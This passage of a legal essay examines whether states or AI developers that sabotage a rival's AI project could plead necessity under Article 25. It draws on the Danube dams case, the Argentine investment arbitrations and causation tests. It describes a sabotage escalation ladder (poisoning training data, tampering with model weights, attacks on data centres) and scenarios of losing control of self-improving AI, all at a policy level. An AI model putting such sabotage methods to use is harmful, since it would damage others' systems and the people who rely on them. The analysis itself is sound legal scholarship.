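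Paragraph 20 of the commentary softens the bar by applying it only when the state's contribution is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Like California's jury instruction, this wording does not mention fault or define "substantial".

### The dams on the Danube

The leading case on the bar concerned two dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build in a treaty signed on 16 September 1977. The larger power station, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, would store water and release it when demand for electricity peaked. A second dam at Nagymaros, about 120 kilometres downstream in Hungary, would even out the surges.

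Hungary changed its position more than once. *Buds to Blossom Later* (Nagy, 2022), by one of Hungary's lawyers in the case, traces the plan to Soviet pressure in the 1960s and dates Hungary's first environmental complaints to 1981. In 1983, at Hungary's request, the two governments slowed the work and postponed the power stations by four years. In February 1989, again at Hungary's request, they agreed to speed the work up by 15 months. Three months later Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned the dam.

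Hungary argued that a "state of ecological necessity" had required this. It feared that the project would damage Budapest's drinking water and dry out wetlands along the river. Czechoslovakia went ahead alone in October 1992 and diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory. The two sides then took the dispute to the ICJ.

In the *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of Article 25. The Court readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity on two grounds unrelated to whether Hungary had contributed to the danger.

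The Court found, among other things, that Hungary had not established a grave and imminent peril. A committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that it did not know enough about the environmental risks and could not say that the harm was certain. The Court held that fear of a possible peril was not enough. It added that a distant peril can still be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable when the state acts.

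Hungary also had other options. It could have tipped gravel into the river below the dam to protect the riverbed, or treated the river water before supplying it to Budapest. Both sides agreed that treatment was possible, and its higher cost did not rule it out as an alternative. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also under way.

In paragraph 57 the Court then considered Hungary's own part in the situation. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific and technical studies, so it was presumably aware of what was known at the time. The treaty included duties to protect water quality and nature. Hungary had asked for a slower schedule in 1983, mainly for economic reasons, and for a faster one in 1989, shortly before it stopped work. The judges concluded that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary could not rely on it, because it had "helped, by act or omission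 to bring it about".

Nothing on that list was illegal, since countries may sign treaties and renegotiate construction schedules. The judgment is therefore good evidence that lawful conduct can count as a contribution. It is less clear whether the conduct must be blameworthy. The Court emphasized what Hungary knew and its sudden change of course, which would not matter much if causation alone were enough. A government could argue from these passages that it loses the plea only if it promoted AI while aware of the danger. Its opponent could reply that paragraph 2(b) contains no such condition.

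The judgment has other weaknesses as a precedent. Hungary's plea had already failed, so the finding on contribution did not affect the result, and the Court set no threshold for how much contribution bars a plea. It also declined to examine Hungary's argument that Czechoslovakia had contributed too, by ignoring ecological dangers before 1989. The judgment therefore gives no guidance on disputes in which both states contributed, as two AI powers usually would have. On the wording of paragraph 2(b), only the contribution of the state invoking necessity matters, so that state could not overcome the bar by showing that the other had contributed too.

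Hungary was also trying to escape a duty it had chosen, because it had signed a treaty that committed it to building the dams it later called dangerous. A state that sabotages a foreign AI project breaks general rules that protect every country, and it has usually made no agreement about the project. To count as having contributed, it would have to have helped create the danger itself, which is harder to trace than the signing of a treaty.

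### Sloane's critique

In *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012), the American law professor Robert Sloane argued that Article 25 has less authority than its treaty-like wording suggests. In the dams case, the ICJ declared that the conditions in the Commission's draft reflected customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do from a sense of legal obligation. The court cited only the draft itself as authority. Four years later, the Commission cited the ICJ in support of the final article.

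Sloane re-examined the older incidents and found a narrower defence. Early writers such as Grotius and Vattel, and the few governments that followed them, allowed necessity when a state's survival or security was at stake, without weighing its interests against another state's. Sloane found no international tribunal that had upheld the plea on its merits before the twenty-first century. In his view, the Commission widened the defence to cover any "essential interest" and added limits that resemble those of national criminal law, including the bar on invoking necessity when the state contributed to the situation.

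Sloane doubts that barring the plea when a state contributed to the danger can work between states, because a state will rarely have had no part in its own emergency. Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's work on the subject for many years, wrote that the peril must be "entirely beyond the control" of the state pleading necessity. Sloane calls this unreasonable, since even a trivial contribution would then defeat the plea. The Commission's requirement that the contribution be "sufficiently substantial" avoids that result but is too abstract to help much. National courts can refine a phrase like this over hundreds of cases, but international courts hear far fewer and often have no power to hear a dispute unless both governments agree.

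Sloane also asks whether a state must be at fault to have contributed to the danger, or whether its conduct is enough. He thinks Article 25 points to conduct, but sees no clear reason why a blameless state should lose the plea. Robinson makes the same complaint about how Colorado's statute treats blameless defendants.

Sloane uses NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia over atrocities in Kosovo to illustrate where the bar might apply. Several scholars argued that many NATO members had helped to create the crisis through nearly a decade of inept policy towards the former Yugoslavia. Sloane asks whether that contribution, if substantial, would rule out an intervention that saved thousands of lives. The bar would not have decided that case, because NATO used military force, which Article 25 does not cover. But the example still shows a difficulty with the rule, since the people in danger would lose their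 rescuer because of failures they had no part in.

A government could not count on a court to set Article 25 aside, because the ICJ applied it again in 2004 and investment tribunals generally assume that it is binding. Even if a court did set it aside, not every government would gain. On Sloane's account, the older defence had no weighing test and did not exclude states that had contributed to the danger, so it would suit a state facing human extinction, which would also end the state. A government trying to prevent a lesser disaster, such as a wave of AI-run attacks on hospitals, might have no necessity plea.

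### The proposal that states deter one another by sabotage

A well-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), would make government sabotage of AI projects an ordinary part of international relations. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to disable the project of any state that makes a bid for superintelligence, and they expect that knowing this will deter states from trying. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position, but that governments would have to maintain it with care.

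They describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary. Wider hostilities are at the top.

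A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears that the rival will lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or that the rival will keep control and dominate everyone else. The first fear fits Article 25 better, because the rival's own population is also at risk and stopping the project serves the rival's interests too. A state that acts only to avoid falling behind is protecting its own position at the rival's expense, and would have trouble showing that its interest outweighs the rival's on any reasonable assessment, as the Commission requires.

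Sabotage might also not remove the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls a similar arrangement the "Threat of Sabotage", warns that countries could still build advanced AI with harmful goals. The forecaster Peter Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If an attack would delay a project by only a few months, the attacker would need to explain how the delay would help, perhaps by allowing time to negotiate an agreement.

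### How far up the ladder necessity reaches

A government may not need a defence for the least severe operations. In *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to develop AI. They think this would probably not be a use of force. It might breach the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, but a carefully designed operation might not. If the operation breaks no rule, it doesn't legally matter whether the state carrying it out helped create the danger. Some governments, however, regard intrusive hacking as a violation of sovereignty in itself.

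Necessity is not available for the most severe response, the use of force. The UN Charter forbids a state to use force against another without that state's consent or Security Council authorisation, except in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. The International Law Commission explains in paragraph 21 of its commentary that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that such rules already regulate. A government that fires missiles at a data centre in another state must therefore justify the strike under the Charter, even if it had no part in creating the danger.

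Article 26 separately provides that no defence in the Commission's articles can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not depart from it even by agreement. The Commission's examples include the bans on aggression, genocide and torture. If an attack on a data centre amounted to aggression, the attacking state could not plead necessity, however many lives it meant to save.

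A state that cannot invoke necessity probably cannot rely on self-defence either. Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to qualify as an imminent armed attack on the United States. As in a dispute between developers, a self-defence claim would be stronger if the rival were about to release a lethal system.

In early 2026 Iran struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to the legal forum Just Security, Iran's bombardment undeniably started an armed conflict with both countries, which brought the law of war into effect. That law has its own allowance for military necessity, which is different from the plea in Article 25. Such strikes can also harm people who have nothing to do with the target. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that some banks in the Emirates reported outages after the strikes on Amazon's centres there.

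Necessity therefore matters mainly for cyberattacks that are unlawful but fall short of a use of force. Locking a foreign laboratory out of its computers for several weeks might be an example. Hacking that wrecks equipment is harder to classify. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, was a use of force, though no state has said so.

This middle ground may shrink. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles. Governments would then have only the kind of attack that Article 25 cannot excuse.

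### Whether a sponsor of AI has contributed

Suppose a government has spent ten years funding AI research, approving data centres and opposing safety rules that might slow its companies down. It then learns that a laboratory abroad is about to let AI systems design their own successors without human supervision. Its cyber agency locks the laboratory out of its own computers. No equipment is damaged, but the other country complains of unlawful intervention.

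If a court considers the danger from advanced AI in general, this government is one of the main contributors. The ICJ's phrase "by act or omission" strengthens the case against it, because a failure to regulate could count alongside the funding. A government that had spent nothing on AI but had let its companies build it without restriction might also be found to have contributed. A country whose ministries had only bought chatbot subscriptions would have a good argument that its contribution was incidental.

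The government would reply that the court should look at the particular emergency, and that the danger came from the foreign laboratory's decision to remove human supervision, with subsidies at home only as background. Paragraph 2(b) refers to "the situation of necessity" but does not specify how broadly to define it. In the dams case the ICJ looked back twelve years, to the signing of the treaty, which favours a broad view. But everything it mentioned concerned the same two dams. The link between one country's subsidies and another country's reckless experiment is looser, unless the subsidies paid for technology that the foreign laboratory was using.

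A change of government would probably not help a state invoke necessity. Hungary was in the middle of a political transformation in 1989, and the ICJ acknowledged that this might have made its policy harder to coordinate, but it still held the country to what earlier governments had done. Likewise, if a state had promoted AI for a decade, its contribution to the danger would still count against it under a new president.

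The timing of a change in policy could matter, at least if fault is relevant. Hungary asked for faster construction three months before it stopped work. A government that announced new AI subsidies in the spring and sabotaged a foreign laboratory in the summer would be in much the same position. A government that had spent several years trying to slow the AI race would have a better case, though its earlier funding would remain part of the record.

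Besides proposing sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to compete in AI by making their own chips, attracting foreign AI scientists and adopting AI-enabled weapons. A government that took all of this advice would add to its contribution to the danger while preparing the attacks for which it might later plead necessity. As with frontier developers, the states best able to act are likely to be those that helped create the danger. A country with no AI industry would have a stronger claim of necessity but perhaps no means of stopping a superpower's project.

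The government would also have to show that sabotage was the only way to avert the danger, but a state with its own AI programme has something to offer in negotiations. It could propose to halt its most dangerous work if the other side did the same, or to open its data centres to inspection in return for access to theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend inspections and greater transparency between rivals. A government that had never made such an offer would, like Hungary, have acted while it could still negotiate.

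If the offer had failed and there was no time for another, the claim could depend on whether ten years of support for AI was "sufficiently substantial". Neither the Commission nor the ICJ has explained how to measure that, and most of the tribunals that have had to try were hearing cases about Argentina's 2001–02 financial crisis.

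## How tribunals measured contribution in the Argentine crisis cases

The Argentine crisis grew out of a 1991 policy that fixed the peso at one US dollar and kept inflation down for a decade. Argentina also privatised its gas and water companies and signed treaties that promised foreign investors fair treatment. Gas companies could calculate their tariffs in dollars and adjust them every six months in line with American producer prices.

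By the late 1990s Argentina's economy was in trouble. On 1 December 2001 the government, fearing a run on the banks, limited withdrawals to 1,000 pesos a month. Dozens of people died in the riots that followed. The president resigned on 20 December, several successors took office and left within days, and the country defaulted on its debt. In January 2002 an Emergency Law ended the fixed exchange rate. The government converted gas tariffs to pesos at the old rate of one peso to the dollar and froze them. By May a peso was worth 28 US cents. Wilson (2012), in *The Enron v. Argentina Annulment Decision*, estimates that most foreign investors immediately lost two-thirds of their income.

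Dozens of investors took Argentina to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body linked to the World Bank. Three arbitrators hear each case. They need not follow earlier rulings, and neither side can appeal.

Argentina could plead necessity under Article 25 and also under its investment treaty with the United States. Article XI of that treaty lets either country take measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or to protect its essential security interests. It does not mention contribution, but some tribunals read the conditions of Article 25 into it, so a ruling about contribution in these cases is sometimes really a ruling about the treaty.

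Argentina's crisis had both domestic and foreign causes. Its provinces overspent, its debts grew, and its labour laws made it hard for the economy to adjust to a fixed exchange rate. But financial crises had also hit Mexico, South-East Asia and Russia, Brazil's currency had collapsed, and the peso had risen with the dollar. A danger from AI would probably have mixed causes too, because one developer's research has its effects mainly through what others do with it.

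### Opposite results in CMS and LG&E

CMS, a Michigan company, owned just under 30% of a firm that transported gas in northern Argentina. In ICSID's *CMS Gas Transmission Company v The Argentine Republic* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded CMS more than US$130 million. It thought the crisis was severe but fell short of total collapse, and that the government could have responded in other ways.

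The tribunal dealt with contribution in two paragraphs. It began with the International Law Commission's requirement that a contribution be "sufficiently substantial". It then observed that most crises of this kind have both domestic and international roots, because the two interact in a global economy. It concluded that "government policies and their shortcomings significantly contributed to the crisis", and that outside factors did not relieve Argentina of responsibility. It traced the policies back to the 1980s but did not identify which ones caused the damage, compare their effect with that of outside factors, or consider whether anyone was at fault.

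If modern crises always have some domestic causes, as the CMS tribunal believed, almost every government will have contributed to its own crisis. Whether that contribution rules out a necessity defence then depends entirely on whether it was "substantial", a term the tribunal applied without explaining.

LG&E, a Kentucky energy company with shares in Argentine gas distributors, complained about the same Emergency Law. In 2006 its ICSID tribunal excused Argentina's conduct between 1 December 2001, when it restricted bank withdrawals, and 26 April 2003, the date the tribunal gave for President Kirchner's election. These arbitrators thought the Argentine state had been close to total collapse. Unemployment was almost 25%, nearly half the population was below the poverty line, and a quarter could not afford enough food. Argentina still had to pay for its breaches outside those 17 months, and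 IAReporter's *Looking Back* puts the amount at more than US$50 million.

The LG&E tribunal found "no serious evidence in the record that Argentina contributed to the crisis". The *Separate Opinion of Professor Antonio Remiro Brotons, Arbitrator*, from a later Argentine case, quotes this finding with approval.

The CMS tribunal in 2005 and the LG&E tribunal in 2006 reached different conclusions about Argentina's contribution to the same crisis, even though one arbitrator, the Brazilian judge Francisco Rezek, sat on both. The burden of proof explains part of the difference. The LG&E tribunal treated a lack of evidence as a point in Argentina's favour, which in effect required the investor to prove contribution. In the earlier case, the investor, CMS, had argued that Argentina bore a heavy burden on necessity as a whole. The tribunal never said who had to prove contribution, but it found against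 Argentina on evidence that pointed both ways.

Neither ruling depended on contribution alone. The CMS tribunal had already found that Argentina had alternatives. The LG&E tribunal excused Argentina under Article XI and added only that Article 25 supported the same conclusion. Reinisch asks in the subtitle of *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration* (2006) whether the tribunals' split was unnecessary.

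### Enron, Sempra and the 2010 annulments

Two more American energy companies won in 2007, Enron with an award of US$106.2 million in May and Sempra with more than US$100 million in September. Both tribunals rejected Argentina's necessity plea, partly because the country had contributed to the crisis. Their agreement with CMS was not fully independent, since the Chilean lawyer Francisco Orrego Vicuña chaired all three tribunals.

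In Enron, Argentina blamed the crisis almost entirely on outside factors, and the investors blamed it almost entirely on Argentina. The tribunal placed the truth "somewhere in between". It concluded that "to an extent there has been a substantial contribution" by Argentina, and that the blame did not fall entirely on outside factors. Under the Commission's commentary, the test is whether the state's own part was large, but the tribunal was satisfied once it knew that outside causes were not the whole explanation. A government responsible for a twentieth of a crisis could not invoke necessity under that approach.

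Argentina asked ICSID to annul both awards. Unlike an appeal court, an annulment committee cannot overturn an award merely because the tribunal got the law wrong, but it can if the tribunal failed to apply the law at all or did not give reasons. In June 2010 a committee annulled the Sempra award because the tribunal had used Article 25 to decide what Article XI meant. That decision did not depend on the meaning of "contributed".

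The Enron committee did examine that question a month later, in ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010). The original tribunal had relied on a report by Sebastián Edwards, an economist who gave evidence for the investors. Edwards thought that outside shocks had played a minor part and that Argentina's "misguided" policies had greatly amplified them. The tribunal concluded directly from this opinion that Argentina had contributed to the situation of necessity.

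The committee held that the tribunal should have decided what "contributed" means in law after establishing the facts and before deciding whether they amounted to a contribution. An economist can help establish the facts, and may be right that a policy made a crisis worse, but that does not settle whether the state should lose a legal defence.

The Enron committee set out several possible meanings:

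- Any causal link is enough, however small the contribution, and even if the state was blameless and could not have foreseen the result.
- The state must have acted deliberately, intending to bring about the emergency.
- The state must have been reckless or negligent.
- Some lesser degree of fault is enough.

The outcome for Argentina depends on which of these readings applies. Under the first, it would have lost even if Edwards had greatly exaggerated the effect of its policies. A test of deliberate conduct would not have defeated its plea, because nobody suggested that it had damaged its economy on purpose to avoid paying gas companies. If the test was negligence, the tribunal needed to know what ministers could have foreseen in the 1990s, not just whether their policies turned out badly.

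The tribunal had described the bar as a way to stop a party from taking advantage of its own fault, which suggests that it did not adopt the first reading. But it never said what kind of fault it meant. The committee did not choose a reading either, because its job was to review the award, not to decide the case again. It annulled the finding on necessity and, as a result, the award of US$106.2 million.

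The committee made the same criticism of the tribunal's finding that Argentina had other options. It gave the example of a state with two ways to protect an essential interest. One breaks international law and has a 90% chance of being 90% effective, or 81% on average. The other is lawful and has a 50% chance of being 60% effective, or 30% on average. The committee asked, without answering, whether the state could claim that the unlawful measure was the "only way" with a very high chance of working well. A developer choosing between sabotage and a lawsuit might face a similar comparison.

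The Enron decision has limits as a guide. The annulment committee faulted the tribunal for not addressing the meaning of "contributed", which the parties had not argued about. Another committee was more restrained in 2007, when it found serious legal errors in the CMS award but left the damages in place. Wilson welcomes the Enron decision but thinks the annulment committees may have exceeded their authority. The decision's lasting value is its list of questions. A developer or government that expects to plead necessity should argue for a definition of "contributed" before it calls experts on causes.

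### Good intentions in Impregilo

Impregilo, an Italian construction company, was the main investor in a water and sewerage concession in a poor part of Buenos Aires Province. In *Impregilo S.p.A. v. Argentine Republic* (2011), an ICSID tribunal accepted that the crisis was a grave and imminent peril, but it rejected the necessity plea because it found that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. It therefore did not decide whether the emergency measures were the only way to deal with the peril. It awarded Impregilo about US$21.3 million.

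This tribunal clearly placed the burden of proof on Argentina, as the party pleading necessity. It repeated the Enron committee's question about fault almost word for word and answered that a state need not have intended the emergency, because a contribution could result from "well-intended but ill-conceived policies". Otherwise, the arbitrators reasoned, a tribunal could apply the bar only by attributing underhanded motives to a government, or to several governments in succession.

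That argument shows only that the bar should not require bad intentions. A negligence test would not require them either, but it would protect a government whose policy was reasonable when adopted and failed later. The word "ill-conceived" suggests some fault in the original decision, but the tribunal did not say how bad a policy must be or whether to judge it with hindsight.

The Impregilo tribunal was more specific than its predecessors about the mixture of causes. It accepted that events abroad had hurt Argentina, but found that years of loose spending, especially by the provinces, and labour and trade policies that did not suit a fixed exchange rate had left the country unable to absorb the shocks. Argentina had therefore contributed to the crisis by making itself vulnerable.

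One of the three arbitrators, Brigitte Stern, disagreed. According to the award, she thought that nobody should lightly assume a state contributed to an economic crisis, and she saw no strong and convincing evidence that Argentina's contribution was substantial. She still agreed that Argentina was liable, because it kept treating the investor unfairly after the crisis ended.

### An objection to deciding contribution first

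In October 2011 the El Paso tribunal extended the bar to Article XI, holding by a majority that a measure cannot be "necessary" under the treaty if the state substantially contributed to the emergency by its acts or omissions. It blamed Argentina for failing to control its deficit, its debts and its rigid labour market. A tribunal hearing a claim by two Mobil companies followed this reasoning closely in ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction and Liability* (2013). It considered contribution first and, after finding it, saw no need to decide whether the emergency measures had been necessary.

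Remiro Brotóns, who sat on the Mobil tribunal, objected in his separate opinion that his colleagues had added a condition the two countries never agreed to, since Article XI does not mention contribution. He would have asked first whether the measures were a reasonable response to the threat. He thought they were, and that it would have been irresponsible not to take them. He compared the investors to shipwrecked passengers who refuse a place in a lifeboat and demand to travel to shore in first class.

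Remiro Brotóns also disagreed about the facts. He relied on Nouriel Roubini, an economist who had given evidence for Argentina and thought no other emerging country had faced outside shocks of that size in such quick succession. Remiro Brotóns added that Argentina had followed much of the advice from international organisations in the 1990s, and that the head of the International Monetary Fund had held it up as an example. He concluded that Argentina's contribution to the crisis was not substantial enough to "prevail over external shocks".

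Remiro Brotóns still agreed with the tribunal that Argentina had to compensate the companies, because it had turned temporary measures into a permanent change of system.

### The choices a judge still has to make

A judge who applies Article 25 to an AI emergency will find a ruling to support almost any position on contribution. Most of the rulings go against a state that contributed, but they rest on a narrow base. Some arbitrators sat on more than one of the tribunals, the findings against Argentina in Enron and Impregilo both drew on Edwards, and the investors in Mobil also relied on him.

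The judge must first decide whether causation is enough or whether the state must also have been at fault. Article 25 mentions only contribution, but the Enron tribunal explained the bar as a way to stop states from profiting from their own wrongs. That explanation supports Sloane's doubt about denying the plea to blameless states. For example, a government that funded harmless-looking mathematics, which others later used to build a dangerous AI system, has done nothing wrong and so would not be profiting from a wrong by pleading necessity.

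If fault matters, the judge also has to decide how to treat a policy adopted in good faith. Suppose a government sincerely backs its AI companies to keep them ahead of less careful ones, and the resulting race creates the emergency. Under Impregilo, the policy counts as a contribution despite the government's good intentions. Under a negligence test, the judge would consider what the government knew when it adopted the policy, who had warned it, and whether it had safer ways to pursue the same aim. That is fairer than judging by results, although expert approval at the time, which Argentina had plenty of, should not be conclusive.

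The rulings suggest at least three answers to the separate question of how large the state's contribution must be. The Enron tribunal found it enough that outside causes were not solely responsible. The Impregilo tribunal found it enough that domestic policies had seriously weakened the country's ability to cope. Remiro Brotóns seems to require that the state's contribution outweigh all other causes.

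Percentages will not always settle this, because causes can amplify each other's effects. Suppose outside shocks alone would have shrunk an economy by 2% and bad policies alone by 1%, but together they shrank it by 10%. Better policies would have avoided eight of the ten points, so the investors can attribute 80% of the damage to the policies. Without the shocks, the country would have avoided nine points, so the government can attribute 90% to the shocks. Both calculations are correct, even though they add up to 170%. Edwards and Roubini may have disagreed less about how the economy worked than about which cause to take as given.

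The same thing could happen with AI. If one company publishes a powerful training method and another uses it without safeguards, each might have caused little danger alone. If a judge asks what percentage of the danger each company caused, the answer will depend on how the expert framed the question. The judge would do better to ask how much smaller the danger would have been without the conduct of the company invoking necessity, and then decide openly whether that reduction is "substantial".

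The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is as mixed as it was in Argentina. The Impregilo tribunal followed the Commission's general rule that a state must prove the defence on which it relies. The structure of Article 25 gives some support to the opposite view, because contribution appears in a separate paragraph as a reason for refusing a plea that would otherwise succeed. It is also difficult to prove that one did not contribute to something. The practical argument for applying Impregilo's rule in an AI case is that the government or developer pleading necessity will hold most of the records of what it funded, built and published. A judge could also divide the burden by requiring the party pleading necessity to disclose those records and the other side to prove from them that the contribution was substantial.

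Finally, the judge has to choose which question to take first. Starting with contribution can save a lot of work, and Article 25 permits it because it rules out necessity "in any case" where the state contributed. Remiro Brotóns's complaint was about the treaty clause, and he also discussed contribution first when he turned to Article 25.

There are still good reasons to examine the emergency first. A judge must decide what the situation was before deciding who contributed to it. The LG&E tribunal gave the Argentine emergency a start date and an end date, and a court in an AI case would need to be as precise about whether the emergency was a decade of competition or one laboratory's experiment. A judge who rejects a plea on contribution alone also does not decide whether the emergency act was needed. Two governments might sabotage a foreign laboratory, one to stop a system that was about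 to kill people and the other because of a false alarm. If both had subsidised AI heavily, a court that considered contribution first could reject both pleas in identical terms.

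## Establishing what an AI developer contributed to the danger

A developer that disables a rival's data centre and pleads necessity will face the question of how much of the danger it created itself, which divided the Argentine tribunals. The legal thresholds differ, but a judge needs to know much the same facts to apply any of them: which danger the developer was trying to avert, what it had done to help bring that danger about, and how much difference its conduct made.

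### Which danger

The danger could be described as advanced AI in general, the race between developers, or one rival's imminent project. A company's contribution, like that of a government that sponsors AI, can be large under one description and small under another. A laboratory that invented methods everybody now uses contributed to advanced AI in general. A well-funded late entrant may have sped up the race without inventing anything. Either may have had little to do with a rival's decision last month to run a reckless experiment.

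A developer pleading necessity will want, and usually need, the danger to be described as narrowly as possible, because disabling one data centre does not end a danger that has built up over a decade. If the judge accepts the narrow description, the evidence has to connect the developer's conduct to the rival's particular project. For example, the rival may have used the developer's published methods, hired its researchers, or cut safety testing to keep up with its releases.

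The developer should have to describe the danger the same way throughout the case. If it argues that the rival's experiment threatened everyone because no company yet knows how to control such a system, then the state of the whole industry is part of the danger, and so is anything the developer did to speed the industry up.

### How developers contribute, and the evidence for it

AI developers contribute to the danger most directly by making AI more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's attempt to lead the industry but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its statement to investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly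 perform its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.

Developers also contribute by giving others the means to build dangerous systems. This is easiest to trace when a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download. The French developer Mistral does this, and told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe. If a rival built its dangerous system from such a model, a judge could easily find that the model's developer had contributed to the danger. Published methods are harder to trace, but a rival's code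 and internal notes may show where an idea came from. Anthropic allows itself to redact details of its training methods from its public risk reports, which limits this kind of contribution. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

Competitive pressure leaves less evidence, because nothing passes from one company to the other. The best evidence is how companies explain their own haste. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. An Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A judge could use that remark as evidence that Anthropic's competitors had contributed to the danger,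 and similar remarks by those competitors as evidence that Anthropic had too.

A developer may also contribute to the danger by weakening its safety commitments. The best-documented example is Anthropic's change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since 2023 the company had committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

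Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the change for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked it but came to view it more favourably. They explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that the old policy had an escape clause that could have let it continue if competitors were less careful. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause. If they are right, dropping the commitment may have made little difference to what Anthropic itself went on to build. They worry more that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. A judge could test that by comparing those companies' policies before and after February 2026.

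A weakened commitment matters only if it relates to the danger in the case. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for gradually abandoning bans on military uses of their models. That could be important evidence if the emergency involved an AI weapon, but it would have little relevance if a laboratory had lost control of an experiment.

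Finally, a developer may have opposed laws that would have restrained its rivals. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic replies that it has long supported mandatory risk assessments. In October 2026, a draft bill of Anthropic's leaked. Mowshowitz judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a bill already before Congress (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He was not sure it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Lobbying is hard to prove as a contribution in any case, because the judge would need evidence that it changed the law and that the lost rule would have stopped this particular rival.

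### Testing for causation

Suppose a rival can build a dangerous system once it has twelve research findings from other companies. Companies A and B each publish eight such findings a year, C publishes six and D publishes two, all at a steady rate. Together they publish 24 a year, so if they start in January, the rival has its twelve by the end of June.

The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Without A, the other three would still have published 16 findings by the end of the year, more than enough for the rival. Leaving out any other company instead gives the same result. On this test, none of the four caused the rival to have a dangerous system by December, even though together they supplied everything it needed. The result is different for the end of June. The rival could not have had its twelve findings by then if any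 of the four had published nothing, so each company, even D, is a but-for cause of the danger existing at that date.

Courts faced this problem long before AI, in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. If each fire-setter could escape liability because the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway, neither would be liable. Many lawyers therefore prefer to ask whether the conduct was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning a group of causes that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that conduct.

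Companies A and B each published eight findings during the year. Together they passed the twelve needed, but neither would have reached twelve alone, so both count as causes. C also counts, because its six findings and A's eight make 14. D does not count, because its two findings cannot bring any single company up to twelve, and any two of the larger companies have at least twelve without it.

This test identifies who contributed to the danger, but not how much. It counts C the same as A, though C published less. Working out how much sooner the danger arrived because of a contribution helps show whether that contribution was substantial. Without A, the remaining companies would have published 16 findings a year and the rival would have waited until the end of September, so A brought the danger forward by three months.

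| Company | Findings a year | But-for cause of the danger by December? | Necessary element of a sufficient set? | Time by which it brought the danger forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | No | Yes | 3 months |
| B | 8 | No | Yes | 3 months |
| C | 6 | No | Yes | 2 months |
| D | 2 | No | No | About half a month |

Time is a useful measure because developers and governments can use it to make AI safer. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" for safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability. If he is right, a company that brings the danger forward by three months removes a meaningful part of that time.

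Still, adding up the months in the table understates the companies' joint effect. A and B each brought the danger forward by three months. But if both had stayed out, C and D would have published only eight findings a year, and the rival would have needed 18 months instead of six. Together, A and B brought the danger forward by a year, twice the sum of their separate figures.

The figures also depend on the companies not affecting one another. Suppose B published eight findings a year only because it was racing A, and would otherwise have published four. Without A, the rival would have had to wait until the end of December, and A's contribution doubles to six months. If A's researchers would instead have done the same work at B, A's contribution falls to zero. Evidence about how competitors reacted can therefore matter more than how many findings each company published.

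A month may also matter more at some times than at others. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to reveal much about the risks of later ones. On that view, a company that sped up AI then did less harm than one that does so now. But companies that sped up AI in 2023 may also have made stronger models arrive sooner, leaving legislators less time to prepare.

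### When a rival's choice breaks the chain

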